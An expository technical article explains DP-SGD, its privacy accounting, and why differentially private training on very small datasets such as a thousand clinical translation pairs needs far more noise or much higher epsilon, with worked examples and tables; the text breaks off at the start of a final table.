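# Differentially private training (DP-SGD) on very small datasets: why low epsilon values are hard to reach

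## Differential privacy and the DP-SGD training algorithm

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a neural network while limiting how much the network can depend on any single training record. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the errors on a small batch of examples. DP-SGD caps each record's contribution at a fixed size, then adds enough random noise to hide what one record still contributes. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the form of the algorithm now used to train deep networks. Google recently trained a language model, VaultGemma, under differential privacy, and Meta maintains an open-source DP-SGD library called Opacus. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy a relatively mature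 technology and points to its use by large technology companies and the US Census Bureau.

DP-SGD struggles on small datasets. Suppose a hospital wants to train a public translation system on about a thousand case notes, each with a professional translation. Neural networks can memorise parts of their training text, so a stranger with access to the system might recover a name or a diagnosis, or work out that a certain patient's note was in the training data. *DP-NMT* (Igamberdiev, Vu and colleagues, 2024) simulates this situation with 1,065 public Spanish–English pairs of COVID-19 clinical text. It considers a company or public authority that trains a translation model on private data and then gives everyone access to it.

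The hospital cannot have a useful model that reveals nothing about any patient, because a useful model has to carry some information from its training data, as Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to DP-fy ML*. Differential privacy instead bounds how much any one note can affect the model. The model may reflect what the notes have in common, but it must come out nearly the same whether or not any one note was in the training data.

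### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if one of them is the other with a single record added or removed. Training involves chance (the batches, the noise), so each dataset leads to a probability distribution over finished networks, not to one fixed network. Write M for the training procedure, ε for epsilon and δ for delta. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

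Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose a patient worries that the trained network will complete a phrase with her surname. Under differential privacy, the probability of this or any other outcome when her note is in the training data is at most e^ε times its probability when the note is absent, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with the two datasets swapped. Because epsilon, the privacy budget, is an exponent, the factor e^ε rises from 1 at epsilon 0 to about 2.7 at epsilon 1 and nearly 3,000 at epsilon 8, though how much risk a given value leaves depends on what an attacker already knows. If epsilon and delta are both zero, removing any one record leaves the distribution of trained networks unchanged. Removing all the records one by one would therefore leave it unchanged too, which means the network has learned nothing from the data.

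Delta covers rare outcomes for which the factor e^ε does not hold. Ponomareva and colleagues explain the usual advice to keep delta far below 1/N, where N is the number of records, with a pessimistic case in which each record, if present, has probability δ of triggering an output that could not occur otherwise. The expected number of exposed records is then δ times N. With a thousand notes and a delta of one in a thousand, one patient's note would be exposed on average. Igamberdiev and colleagues set delta to 10^-8, which lowers the expected number for their clinical corpus to about 0.00001. Failures are also less severe with the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD than in this hypothetical case, because a somewhat looser bound still holds when the epsilon bound fails.

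The guarantee is a worst case because the inequality has to hold for every pair of neighbours and every set of outcomes. Some pairs differ by a very unusual record, such as the note of the only patient with a rare disease. A guarantee that held only on average over patients could leave that person exposed. The sets of outcomes cover every test an attacker could run on the network, including tests not yet invented. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the training procedure, holds the model's parameters and controls some or even all of the other records. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) stress in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that the bound also doesn't depend on the attacker's side knowledge or computing power. They justify this worst-case approach by noting that older anonymisation techniques failed once attackers could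 bring in information from elsewhere.

Researchers often picture the definition of differential privacy as a game, which *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes as follows. A trainer tosses a coin to decide whether to include one particular record in the training data. The attacker knows both candidate datasets and all the training settings, sees the result, and guesses which dataset the trainer used. If epsilon and delta are small, no strategy can keep both false alarms and misses low.

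Defining neighbouring datasets requires choosing what counts as a record (a sentence, a document or everything from one person) and whether the datasets differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. The add-or-remove definition fits an attacker who wants to know whether a patient is in the data, while replacement better fits one who already knows that she is and wants to learn what her note contains. Replacement is stricter because swapping a record can change a sum twice as much as deleting it. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the general conversion from add-or-remove to replacement doubles epsilon and also raises delta. Most software, including Opacus, computes epsilon under the add-or-remove definition.

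### One update of DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues added noise to the gradients during training rather than to the parameters of the finished network. They did so because nobody has a useful, tight description of how a deep network's final parameters depend on one record, and noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless. A record's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction and steepness in which the error on that record changes. Ponomareva and colleagues trace the idea to Song and colleagues, who added noise to gradient descent for linear classifiers in 2013, and to Bassily and colleagues, who worked out in 2014 how choosing batches at random helps privacy. Clipping made it possible to extend the method to deep networks, whose gradients have no natural size limit.

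One update runs like this:

1. Draw a random batch with an expected size of L records.
2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to length C, the clipping norm, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction; a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, with standard deviation σC in every coordinate, where σ (sigma) is the noise multiplier.
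6. Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

A network with two parameters is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the batch has three notes, with C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Note | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tumour | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Broken wrist | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| Cough | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

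The clipped gradients sum to (1.1, 0.3). If the noise is (−0.4, 0.9), the noisy sum is (0.7, 1.2), and dividing by three gives (0.23, 0.40). With a learning rate of 0.1, the two parameters fall by 0.023 and 0.040.

Without the tumour note, the sum before noise would have been (0.5, −0.5). The note shifts the sum by (0.6, 0.8), a distance of exactly 1, which is C. The shift would have been the same if the note's gradient had been (3000, 4000). Clipping limits each record's shift to at most C so that noise of a known size can hide any record, however unusual.

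Clipping can also change the direction of the average gradient. Before clipping, the three gradients average (1.17, 1.17), a direction of 45 degrees; afterwards they average (0.37, 0.10), about 15 degrees. The update now favours the wrist note because clipping has removed most of the tumour note's weight. Raising C reduces this distortion but increases the noise proportionally. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training.

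In this example, the noise is almost as large in norm as the sum it is added to. The noise in the average has standard deviation σC/L, so a larger batch reduces it, but a small dataset limits the batch size.

DP-SGD adds noise once, to the sum of the gradients. The appendix to *DP-NMT* prints a version that adds separate noise to each record's gradient before averaging, though this may only be a slip of notation. Independent noise on each of L gradients adds up to √L times as much noise on the sum as a single draw, or 16 times as much at the batch size of 256 that Igamberdiev and colleagues chose for their clinical corpus. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2024) builds on the same software and prints the algorithm as Abadi and colleagues wrote it, with a single draw of noise outside the sum.

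### How batches form

The sampling rate q is the expected batch size L divided by the number of records N. For a corpus of about a thousand notes and batches of 256, q is roughly a quarter. Two ways of forming batches are the most common, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) treats them as the standard two.

In Poisson sampling, each record enters each batch independently with probability q, so batch sizes vary. With 1,000 records and q = 0.25, a typical batch has between about 236 and 264 records. Four updates draw 1,000 records on average, but nearly a third of the dataset is never drawn, and other records are drawn two or three times. Most non-private training instead shuffles the records, cuts the list into batches of fixed size, and uses each record exactly once per pass, or epoch. Abadi and colleagues shuffled in practice but assumed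 independent draws in their analysis for convenience. Opacus now uses Poisson sampling by default.

Step 6 divides by the expected batch size L because the actual size varies under Poisson sampling. A batch can even be empty, and *Beyond Data Splitting* (2026) uses a fixed divisor so that the update stays well defined in that case. Dividing by a constant chosen in advance does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Wang and colleagues argue that a divisor computed from the private data, such as the actual batch size, can weaken it.

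### From one update to a whole training run

Random batches help privacy because an attacker who sees an update does not know whether the patient's note was in the batch. If an update is (ε, δ)-private for the records in the batch and ε is small, it is roughly (qε, qδ)-private for the full dataset, where q is the sampling rate. At a sampling rate of 0.25, an epsilon of 0.1 for the batch becomes about 0.025 for the dataset.

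Training takes many updates, and each one reveals a little more about the data. Differential privacy composes, meaning that several private computations on the same data are still private together, but with a larger epsilon and delta. The simplest rule adds up the epsilons and the deltas. This overstates the privacy loss because the noise is drawn independently for each update, so a long run of unlucky draws is improbable. Tighter bounds on epsilon grow roughly with the square root of the number of updates.

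A second property, invariance to post-processing, means that any calculation on the noisy gradients leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged, provided it does not use the private data again. Updating the parameters and translating sentences with the finished model are both such calculations. The hospital could therefore publish every intermediate version of the network under the same epsilon.

The privacy accountant calculates the total epsilon of a training run from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of updates T and the chosen delta. The calculation does not use the notes themselves. It also does not use C, because the noise already scales with C. Trainers can therefore work out epsilon before they start, or fix a target epsilon and solve for the σ that meets it.

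The privacy analysis assumes that the attacker knows everything except whether one record is in the dataset, and that this record's clipped gradient has the full length C. Subtracting all the known gradients leaves the attacker with a single noisy number along the record's gradient direction, measured in units of C. If the record is absent, this number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the record is present, the number comes from that same distribution with probability 1 − q, and from one with mean 1 and the same standard deviation with probability q. The accountant measures how well anyone could tell these two cases apart after seeing T such numbers.

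Abadi and colleagues calculated epsilon for a whole training run with a method they called the moments accountant. For each possible result, they took the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities on the two neighbouring datasets, a quantity known as the privacy loss. They bounded the higher moments of this loss for each update, added the bounds across updates, and converted the total into an epsilon. For 10,000 updates with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10^-5, this gave an epsilon of 1.26, while the best earlier composition theorem gave 9.34. After 40,000 updates the figures were 2.55 and 24.22, so four times as many updates roughly doubled epsilon under the new method.

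Accountants have improved since, most recently by computing the distribution of the privacy loss numerically. Ponomareva and colleagues compare a numerical accountant with one based on Rényi differential privacy, which is closely related to the moments method, for a million records, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10^-6. For one epoch the Rényi accountant gives an epsilon of 1.2 and the numerical one 0.59; for 100 epochs they give 4.95 and 4.62. The network's actual leakage is the same in both calculations, so the accountants differ only in the upper limit they prove, and over a long run that difference is fairly small. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the standard Opacus routine, in which either kind of accountant computes epsilon assuming Poisson sampling.

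An epsilon value is therefore incomplete on its own. Vu and colleagues report theirs along with what counts as a record (a sentence or a document), how neighbouring datasets differ (by adding or removing a record), the sampling method (Poisson), the accountant (Rényi) and the delta (10^-8). They add that the guarantee covers a single training run, not the trial runs they used to choose settings.

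### Pretrained models and BLEU

A thousand notes are too few to train a translation model from scratch, so the usual approach is to fine-tune a model already trained on a large public corpus, using DP-SGD on the private records. Igamberdiev and colleagues start from mT5, a multilingual text model. The privacy guarantee then covers only the private records, so it does not protect people whose words appear in the public corpus.

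These studies mostly measure translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human reference translation. Unrelated sentences score around zero, but a good translation can also score badly if its wording differs from the reference. Trained without differential privacy, the mT5 model of Igamberdiev and colleagues reached 36.2 on WMT-16, a standard German–English benchmark with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for training and validation.

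## Why fewer records mean more noise at the same epsilon

If epsilon, delta and the number of updates stay the same, halving the number of records doubles the noise on every averaged gradient. The hospital's thousand notes therefore need about 4,000 times as much noise as the 4.5 million sentence pairs of WMT-16. Larger batches barely change this, because doubling the batch size averages the noise over twice as many records but also requires adding almost twice as much noise.

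### Privacy loss as a distance between two bell curves

As before, the worst-case attacker sees one noisy number per update, with standard deviation σ. Suppose first that every update uses every record, so the sampling rate q is 1. Each number then has mean 0 without the patient's note and 1 with it. The attacker can add up the T numbers from the whole run to get a sum with mean 0 or T. The sum's standard deviation is σ√T, because the variances of independent noise add. If the attacker divides the sum by σ√T, the two possible distributions are bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres √T/σ apart.

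This distance is μ (mu). Dong, Roth and Su introduced it as a measure of privacy in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). A training procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution of width 1 has its centre at 0 or at μ. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the conversion to epsilon and delta, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

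δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10^-8, μ is about 0.196. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) lists consistent values in its conversion table, with 0.24 for a delta of 10^-6 and 0.18 for 10^-9. At a μ of 0.196, an attacker who accepts a 10% false alarm rate has about a 14% chance of detecting a record that is present.

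Random batches shrink the distance. A record now takes part in a fraction q of the updates, so the attacker's sum has mean qT instead of T. The uncertainty about when the record takes part also adds q(1 − q) to the variance of each number. This is at most 0.25, which hardly matters next to σ² when σ is large. Ignoring it gives

μ ≈ q√T/σ

Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, prove that the error from ignoring it disappears as the number of updates grows at a fixed epsilon and delta. Bu and colleagues give a more general approximation, μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so this reduces to the simple approximation, μ ≈ q√T/σ.

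In *TAN Without a Burn*, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) arrive at the same quantity by comparing the signal from one record with the noise over a whole run. Their squared signal-to-noise ratio is q²T/(2σ²), or μ²/2, and they call the inverse of the ratio the total amount of noise. When they varied σ, q and T but kept that total fixed, epsilon stayed constant as long as σ was above about 2.

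The result also holds without Poisson sampling. In *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, van Dijk and Ertan (2026) study a scheme that assigns each record to exactly one randomly chosen batch per epoch. For one epoch of M batches, their μ is √((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(M − 1)). Bu and colleagues' formula gives the same expression with M in place of M − 1.

### Why batch size cancels

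Since q is L/N, solving for σ gives

σ = L√T/(Nμ)

Doubling the batch makes each record twice as likely to take part in an update, so σ has to double too. But DP-SGD then divides the noisy sum by L, and the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient is

σC/L = C√T/(Nμ)

The batch size has dropped out. What remains is the number of updates, the number of records and the privacy level.

The quantity σ/L is the noise-batch ratio. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, defined their training runs by this ratio because σ governs privacy, but the noise on the average gradient is a better guide to how well a model learns. Sander and colleagues tested that idea on images by changing σ and L together while keeping σ/L and the number of updates fixed. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images. On ImageNet,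 which has 1.2 million images, small batches did slightly better. The relation was regular enough that they could tune their settings with batches of 128 and then do a single compute-intensive run with batches of 16,384.

They also trained on portions of CIFAR-10 with σ = 3, L = 4,096 and T = 2,500 throughout, so the noise on the averaged gradient stayed the same. With all 50,000 images, epsilon was 7.1 and accuracy was 74.0%. With 5,000 images, epsilon rose to 150.3, a much weaker privacy guarantee, and accuracy fell to 59.9%.

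Epsilon rose 21-fold for a tenfold cut in data because it does not grow in proportion to μ. Sander and colleagues approximate it as

ε ≈ μ²/2 + μ√(2 ln(1/δ))

In their experiment, μ rises from about 1.4 to 13.7, where the squared term is the largest. With their δ = 1/N, the approximation gives ε values of 7.3 and 150, close to the accountant's values.

### Noise over a whole training run

Looking at a single update overstates the problem somewhat, because independent noise partly cancels over many updates while a consistent signal accumulates. After T updates, the summed noise on one coordinate has standard deviation √T × C√T/(Nμ), or CT/(Nμ). In a network with d trained parameters, the noise vector has d such coordinates, so its length is about √d times the noise on one coordinate. In *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection*, Bao, Bauer and Bindschaedler (2022) use the same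 square-root growth to explain why complex models lose more under differential privacy.

The signal is the sum of the averaged clipped gradients. No clipped gradient is longer than C, so T updates of the expected batch size can add up to a length of at most CT. Dividing noise by signal gives

whole-run noise / largest possible signal ≈ √d/(Nμ)

The number of updates and the clipping norm also cancel, so at a given privacy level the ratio depends only on the number of trained parameters and the number of records.

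### Three translation corpora at epsilon 1

Igamberdiev and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small on three corpora of very different sizes. Besides WMT-16 and the clinical cases, they used the Business Scene Dialogue corpus, which contains fictional Japanese–English business conversations. They trained for up to 25 epochs with a delta of 10^-8. They round up the number of batches per epoch, which gives 125, 275 and 125 updates over 25 epochs. The paper does not report σ, so the last three columns below are calculated from these settings at epsilon 1.

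| Corpus | Records (N) | Batch size (L) | Updates (T) | σ | Noise-batch ratio | Whole-run noise ÷ largest signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-16 | 4,551,054 | 1,048,576 | 125 | 13 | 0.000013 | 0.02 |
| Business dialogue | 22,051 | 2,048 | 275 | 8 | 0.0038 | 4 |
| Clinical cases | 1,065 | 256 | 125 | 14 | 0.054 | 83 |

The calculation assumes Poisson sampling, one draw of noise per batch, all 25 epochs, and training all of mT5-small's roughly 300 million parameters. The last column scales with the square root of the parameter count, so a 20% error in the count would change it by about 10%. Stopping before 25 epochs would lower σ but leave the last column unchanged. The record counts include validation data, so the real training sets are somewhat smaller and the real noise is somewhat larger.

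The WMT-16 and clinical runs have almost the same σ, but DP-SGD divides the noise by the batch size, which is about a million records for WMT-16 and 256 for the clinical run. The clinical gradient therefore has 4,273 times as much noise, which is exactly the ratio of the two corpus sizes.

In one update of the clinical run, the noise vector is about 930 times as long as the longest possible averaged gradient. Over the whole run, the ratio falls to 83 because the noise from different updates partly cancels, while the gradients can add up. For WMT-16, the ratio is 0.22 for one update and 0.02 for the whole run.

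The ratio of 83 counts noise in all of the model's roughly 300 million directions together. Along the signal's own direction, the noise over the whole run has a standard deviation of only about half a percent of the largest possible signal. In the other directions, the parameters drift at random, by at least 83 units for each unit they move in a useful direction. How much this drift harms the model depends on whether its errors are sensitive to all those directions or only a few. The clinical model scored about 0.5 BLEU at epsilon 1, so something clearly harmed its performance.

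### How much relief a weaker guarantee buys

The hospital could accept a higher epsilon or a higher delta. For its 1,065 records, the formula gives these values:

| Epsilon | Delta | μ | Whole-run noise ÷ largest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-8 | 0.20 | 83 |
| 1 | 10^-4 | 0.31 | 52 |
| 5 | 10^-8 | 0.88 | 19 |
| 5 | 10^-4 | 1.26 | 13 |

Raising epsilon from 1 to 5 cuts the noise by a factor of about 4.5. Raising delta by a factor of 10,000 cuts it by only a little over a third, because the noise scales roughly with the square root of ln(1/δ). Raising delta that much is a poor trade for the patients, because the expected number of exposed notes rises to about 0.1 in the pessimistic case described earlier.

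Together, the two changes reduce the noise by a factor of about 6, but the gap between the clinical corpus and WMT-16 is a factor of more than 4,000. With a delta of 10^-8, the hospital would need an epsilon of about 220 to bring the whole-run ratio down to 1. To match the ratio that WMT-16 has at epsilon 1, it would need an epsilon of around 350,000. If it kept epsilon at 1 and collected more notes instead, it would need about 88,000 notes to reach a ratio of 1.

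The stricter replacement definition of neighbouring datasets requires twice as much noise. The version of the algorithm in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* therefore adds noise of 2σC/L to the average instead of σC/L. If the hospital wanted this protection at the same μ, every ratio in the table would double.

There is more room to lower the ratio by training fewer parameters, though it falls only with the square root of their number. Training 3 million parameters instead of 300 million would cut the ratio tenfold, to about 8 at epsilon 1. Bao and colleagues found that smaller networks can be more accurate under differential privacy. On CIFAR-10, one of their fully connected networks beat another with 32 times as many parameters by 3.5 percentage points when both were trained privately at the same epsilon. Without privacy, the larger network was almost 12 points better. Their proof covers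 only linear models that receive noise once, after training, so the evidence for DP-SGD is experimental. They also found that noise harms deep networks more than wide ones with the same number of parameters, so the square root of the parameter count predicts the harm from noise less reliably than it predicts the amount of noise.

### Small sigma and the value of large batches

Batch size cancels only when σ is large. When σ is well below 1, a shift of 1 stands out from the noise, so the attacker can often recognise the individual updates that included the record, and random sampling hides very little. This explains why trainers have long found that large batches help private training.

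The more general formula of Bu and colleagues puts a size on this effect. Solving it for the noise-batch ratio gives

σ/L ≈ √T/(Nμ) × σ√(e^(1/σ²) − 1)

The first factor is the earlier result. The second is a penalty for small σ:

| σ | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.02 |

The true penalty can be larger than the formula gives. Gomez and colleagues warn that such approximations, which hold in the limit of many updates, can understate epsilon, and they recommend computing μ from a numerical accountant instead. In their tests, a single μ described DP-SGD almost perfectly when σ was at least 2 and T at least 400. The three translation runs have fewer than 400 updates, but their σ is several times higher, and the formula becomes exact when each batch is the whole dataset.

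Bu and colleagues' runs on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, show how fast the penalty grows. With σ = 0.7 and 45 epochs, their μ was 1.13, while q√T/σ gives 0.63. With σ = 0.5 and 100 epochs, their μ was 4.78, while q√T/σ gives 1.31, and epsilon reached 31. Sander and colleagues call this surge a "privacy wall". In their calculations, no setting with σ below about 0.5 had a meaningful epsilon. They believe the surge is real and not a weakness of the accounting, at least against an attacker who sees every update.

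When σ is small, doubling L and σ together lowers μ, sometimes steeply, without changing the noise on the averaged gradient. The only drawback is the extra computation. Once σ reaches 2 to 4, further doubling gains almost nothing. Sander and colleagues point out that the best earlier systems already used values in that range, found by trial and error.

Räisä and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting the variance of the gradient into two parts, one from the random choice of records and one from the added noise. Larger batches always reduce the first part. They don't change the second part in the limit of many updates, and they reduced it in every case with fewer updates that the researchers computed. Noise is therefore lowest when every update uses the whole dataset. On this account, random sampling saves computation but never produces a better model than full batches would.

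*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves that if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M) for one epoch of M batches, some attack must succeed fairly often. The clinical run has five batches per epoch, which puts this limit at 0.56. Below that, the best attacker's detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at least 39 percentage points after one epoch. At epsilon 1, the clinical run has a σ of about 14, roughly 25 times the limit, so the limit does not constrain it.

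### A small dataset runs out of batch size

The clinical run already gets nearly all the benefit that large batches can give. At L = 256, the penalty factor is only about 0.1% above 1. Using all 1,065 records in every update would raise σ from 14 to 57 but reduce the noise on the averaged gradient by only about 0.1%. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that returns from larger batches start to diminish at around N√(ε/T) records. For the clinical corpus at epsilon 1, that is about 95 records, well below the 256 in use.

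Larger batches would also reduce the variance from the random choice of records, but that variance is already negligible compared with the added noise. In the clinical run, the random choice contributes an error with a typical length of at most about 0.05C per update, while the added noise has a length of about 930C.

To reach the noise-batch ratio of WMT-16 with a σ of 14, the hospital would need batches of about 1.1 million notes, a thousand times as many as it has. Copying notes to fill the batches wouldn't help, because a thousand copies of one patient's note would have a thousand times the influence on the gradient sum, and the noise would have to grow by the same factor to protect that patient's privacy equally well.

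A small dataset also cannot get by with little noise by spreading its records over many small batches. Van Dijk and Ertan calculate how many batches one epoch with σ = 1 needs to keep the best attacker's detection rate at most one percentage point above the false-alarm rate. Their proof requires about 1.14 million batches, or 11.4 million records at ten per batch. This bound is conservative, and their numerical check of the same formula implies that about 2,700 batches would be enough. A dataset of 1,065 notes is too small to fill even that many batches with one note each.

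For a large dataset, by contrast, batch size can limit how much extra records reduce the noise. McKenna and colleagues computed how the noise-batch ratio changes when records, batch size or epsilon double while the number of updates stays fixed. Extra records soon stopped helping when batches were small, but doubling records and batch size together kept reducing the noise. In the clinical example, if the hospital kept its batches of 256 and collected ten times as many notes, the noise would fall about ninefold. Another tenfold increase would cut it by a factor of three at most, because σ would already be about 0.5.

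A dataset of a thousand records is far from that point. Almost every record added to it reduces the noise in full proportion, while more computing power barely reduces it.

### How many updates to make

At a fixed μ, the noise in every update grows with √T. If the hospital trained for one epoch instead of 25, it would make 5 updates instead of 125, and each would have about a fifth of the noise. The whole-run ratio would still be 83, because the signal would accumulate over fewer updates. With a single update, the noise would be 83 times as long as the longest possible gradient.

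A trainer therefore has to choose between many noisy steps and a few less noisy ones. Training for very few steps works badly even without noise, because a gradient describes the slope of the loss only near the current parameters and has to be recomputed as they change.

To find the best compromise on ImageNet, Sander and colleagues kept σ at 2.5 and changed the batch size and the number of updates so that μ stayed constant, raising the learning rate when there were fewer updates. In trial runs that used less compute but had equivalent noise, accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher with 18,000 updates than with 72,000. Compared with 72,000 updates, it was 6.2 points lower with 9,000 and 1.9 points lower with 288,000. In the full-size runs at an epsilon of about 8, accuracy was 39.2% with 18,000 updates and 36.1% with 72,000. The number of updates matters, but a gain of three points is small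 compared with the difference between training on a thousand records and training on a million.

A convergence bound suggests why tuning T has so little to offer on a tiny corpus. Räisä and colleagues quote it from work on a variant of DP-SGD that rescales gradients to a common length instead of clipping them. The bound limits how large the gradient can still be at the best point of training, and it grows with

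(1/√T) × √(1 + σ²d/L²)

Replacing σ/L with √T/(Nμ) turns this into

√(1/T + d/(Nμ)²)

More updates shrink the first term of the bound but not the second, which is the square of the whole-run ratio. For WMT-16 at epsilon 1, the two terms are equal at about 2,650 updates, so longer training could still improve the bound. For the two small corpora, business and clinical, the second term is already larger after a single update, so longer training would barely improve it. This is an upper bound and does not predict what a given network will do.

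### Clipping and the size of the real signal

Clipping also causes error, because it shifts the average gradient in a consistent direction. The added noise averages out to zero, so more records or repeated runs would reduce its effect, but they would not remove the bias from clipping. A million notes in the same proportions as the earlier three-note example would show the same shift, with or without noise. The formula √d/(Nμ) does not include this bias.

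Clipping bias is harder to avoid on small datasets. Raising the clipping threshold C reduces the bias but adds noise, which training on millions of records may be able to tolerate. With only a thousand notes, the noise vector is already far longer than the signal, so raising C makes the trained model worse.

Lowering C stops helping once it is below the length of nearly every gradient, because signal and noise then shrink equally, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Many people train in that range. McKenna and colleagues used a clipping norm of 1 and checked that it cut most gradients, and Sander and colleagues saw no improvement from other values. In that range, nearly every note has the same weight in the average, however badly the model translates it, so the average depends on the directions of the gradients and hardly on their lengths.

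The directions also make the largest possible signal a generous standard. To reach it, every note's clipped gradient would need to have length C and point the same way as all the others in every update. Gradients from different notes mostly point in different directions. If every clipped gradient has length C and the average cosine between two notes' gradients is 0.01, an illustrative value, the average over all 1,065 notes has a length of about 0.1C, and the clinical ratio rises from 83 to about 800. The direction of the average also changes during training, and gradients shrink once the model fits the notes. A ratio of 83 is therefore the best case when all 300 million parameters are trained.

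## Limits that apply to every private learning method

Part of the accuracy lost by training privately on a small dataset follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no private algorithm can avoid it. A better algorithm than DP-SGD might still lose less accuracy at the same epsilon.

### Patterns that occur in only a few records

Suppose each sentence is a record and a certain medical term occurs in k sentences. Removing those sentences one at a time takes k steps, and the datasets before and after each step are neighbours. If delta is zero, each step changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so all k steps together change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). This is called group privacy.

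| Sentences containing the term | Largest factor at epsilon 1 | Largest factor at epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.7 |

Suppose a system trained without the sentences that contain the term has a 0.01% chance of translating it correctly. At epsilon 1, adding one of these sentences can raise the chance to at most 0.027%, and adding three can raise it to at most 0.2%. Adding ten could in principle raise it to 100%. At epsilon 0.1, adding ten can raise it to at most 0.027%. For a 50% chance, the term has to occur in at least 9 sentences at epsilon 1 and at least 86 at epsilon 0.1.

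This limit does not depend on corpus size, but corpus size determines how many terms it affects. A term that occurs once per thousand sentences appears about once in a corpus of 1,065 sentences and about 4,550 times in one the size of WMT-16. The limit also applies to a whole corpus. At an epsilon of 0.001, all 1,065 records together can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.9, so no method could learn much from them.

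A positive delta loosens the limit by adding δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) to the probability. At epsilon 1 and a delta of 10^-8, this adds about 10^-7 for three sentences and 10^-4 for ten. At a delta of 10^-4, it adds about 10^-3 for three sentences. For ten, it adds more than 1, so the limit has no effect.

DP-SGD learns less from rare terms than the general group privacy limit allows. Dong, Roth and Su showed that with Gaussian noise, the distance μ between the two bell curves grows in proportion to k. At epsilon 1 and a delta of 10^-8, μ is about 0.2 for one sentence and 2 for ten. Ten sentences can raise a 1 in 10,000 chance to only about 4%. Group privacy therefore does not rule out a method that learns more about a single term at the same epsilon and delta.

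### Estimating many numbers at once

A method that has to learn many things at once has much less room for improvement. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) proved lower bounds on the error of any private method, starting with the simple task of computing an average. Each record in the proof is a list of d numbers, each either 1/√d or −1/√d, so every record has Euclidean length 1. In the hospital's case, the numbers could represent answers to d yes-or-no questions about a note.

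Take any (ε, δ)-private method with delta well below 1/N. For some dataset, its estimate of the average will, with a probability of at least one third, have an error of at least a constant times

min(1, √d/(εN))

An estimate of all zeros uses no data and has an error of at most 1. Once √d/(εN) reaches 1, a private method may therefore do little better than ignoring the records. If delta is zero, d replaces √d, which makes the bound worse.

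This bound has nearly the same form as the whole-run noise ratio for DP-SGD, √d/(Nμ), because each DP-SGD update estimates an average of clipped gradients. On the hardest datasets, no private method can avoid the growth with √d or the need for more records.

Bassily and colleagues extended the result from averages to learning with a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. In their hard example, the parameters must stay inside a ball of radius 1, and the best ones point in the direction of the average record. If a private learner could find that direction accurately, rescaling its answer would estimate the average more accurately than the bound for averages allows. The learner's loss per record must therefore exceed the minimum by an amount on the order of √d/(εN). A noisy form of stochastic gradient descent achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so the lower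 bound is close to what an algorithm can achieve on these problems.

The excess loss per record falls faster as the dataset grows if the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola in every direction. It is then on the order of d/(ε²N²), so doubling the number of records cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. The loss is not guaranteed to have this shape in neural network fine-tuning.

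### When privacy costs more than sampling

Even without privacy, a thousand notes give only an estimate of what is true of all the hospital's patients. This sampling error scales as 1/√N, while the privacy error scales as 1/N. The privacy error is larger on small datasets but falls faster as N grows, and the two are equal when N = d/ε². The following table compares them for d = 10,000, leaving out constant factors.

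| Records (N) | Sampling error | Privacy error at epsilon 1 | Privacy error at epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
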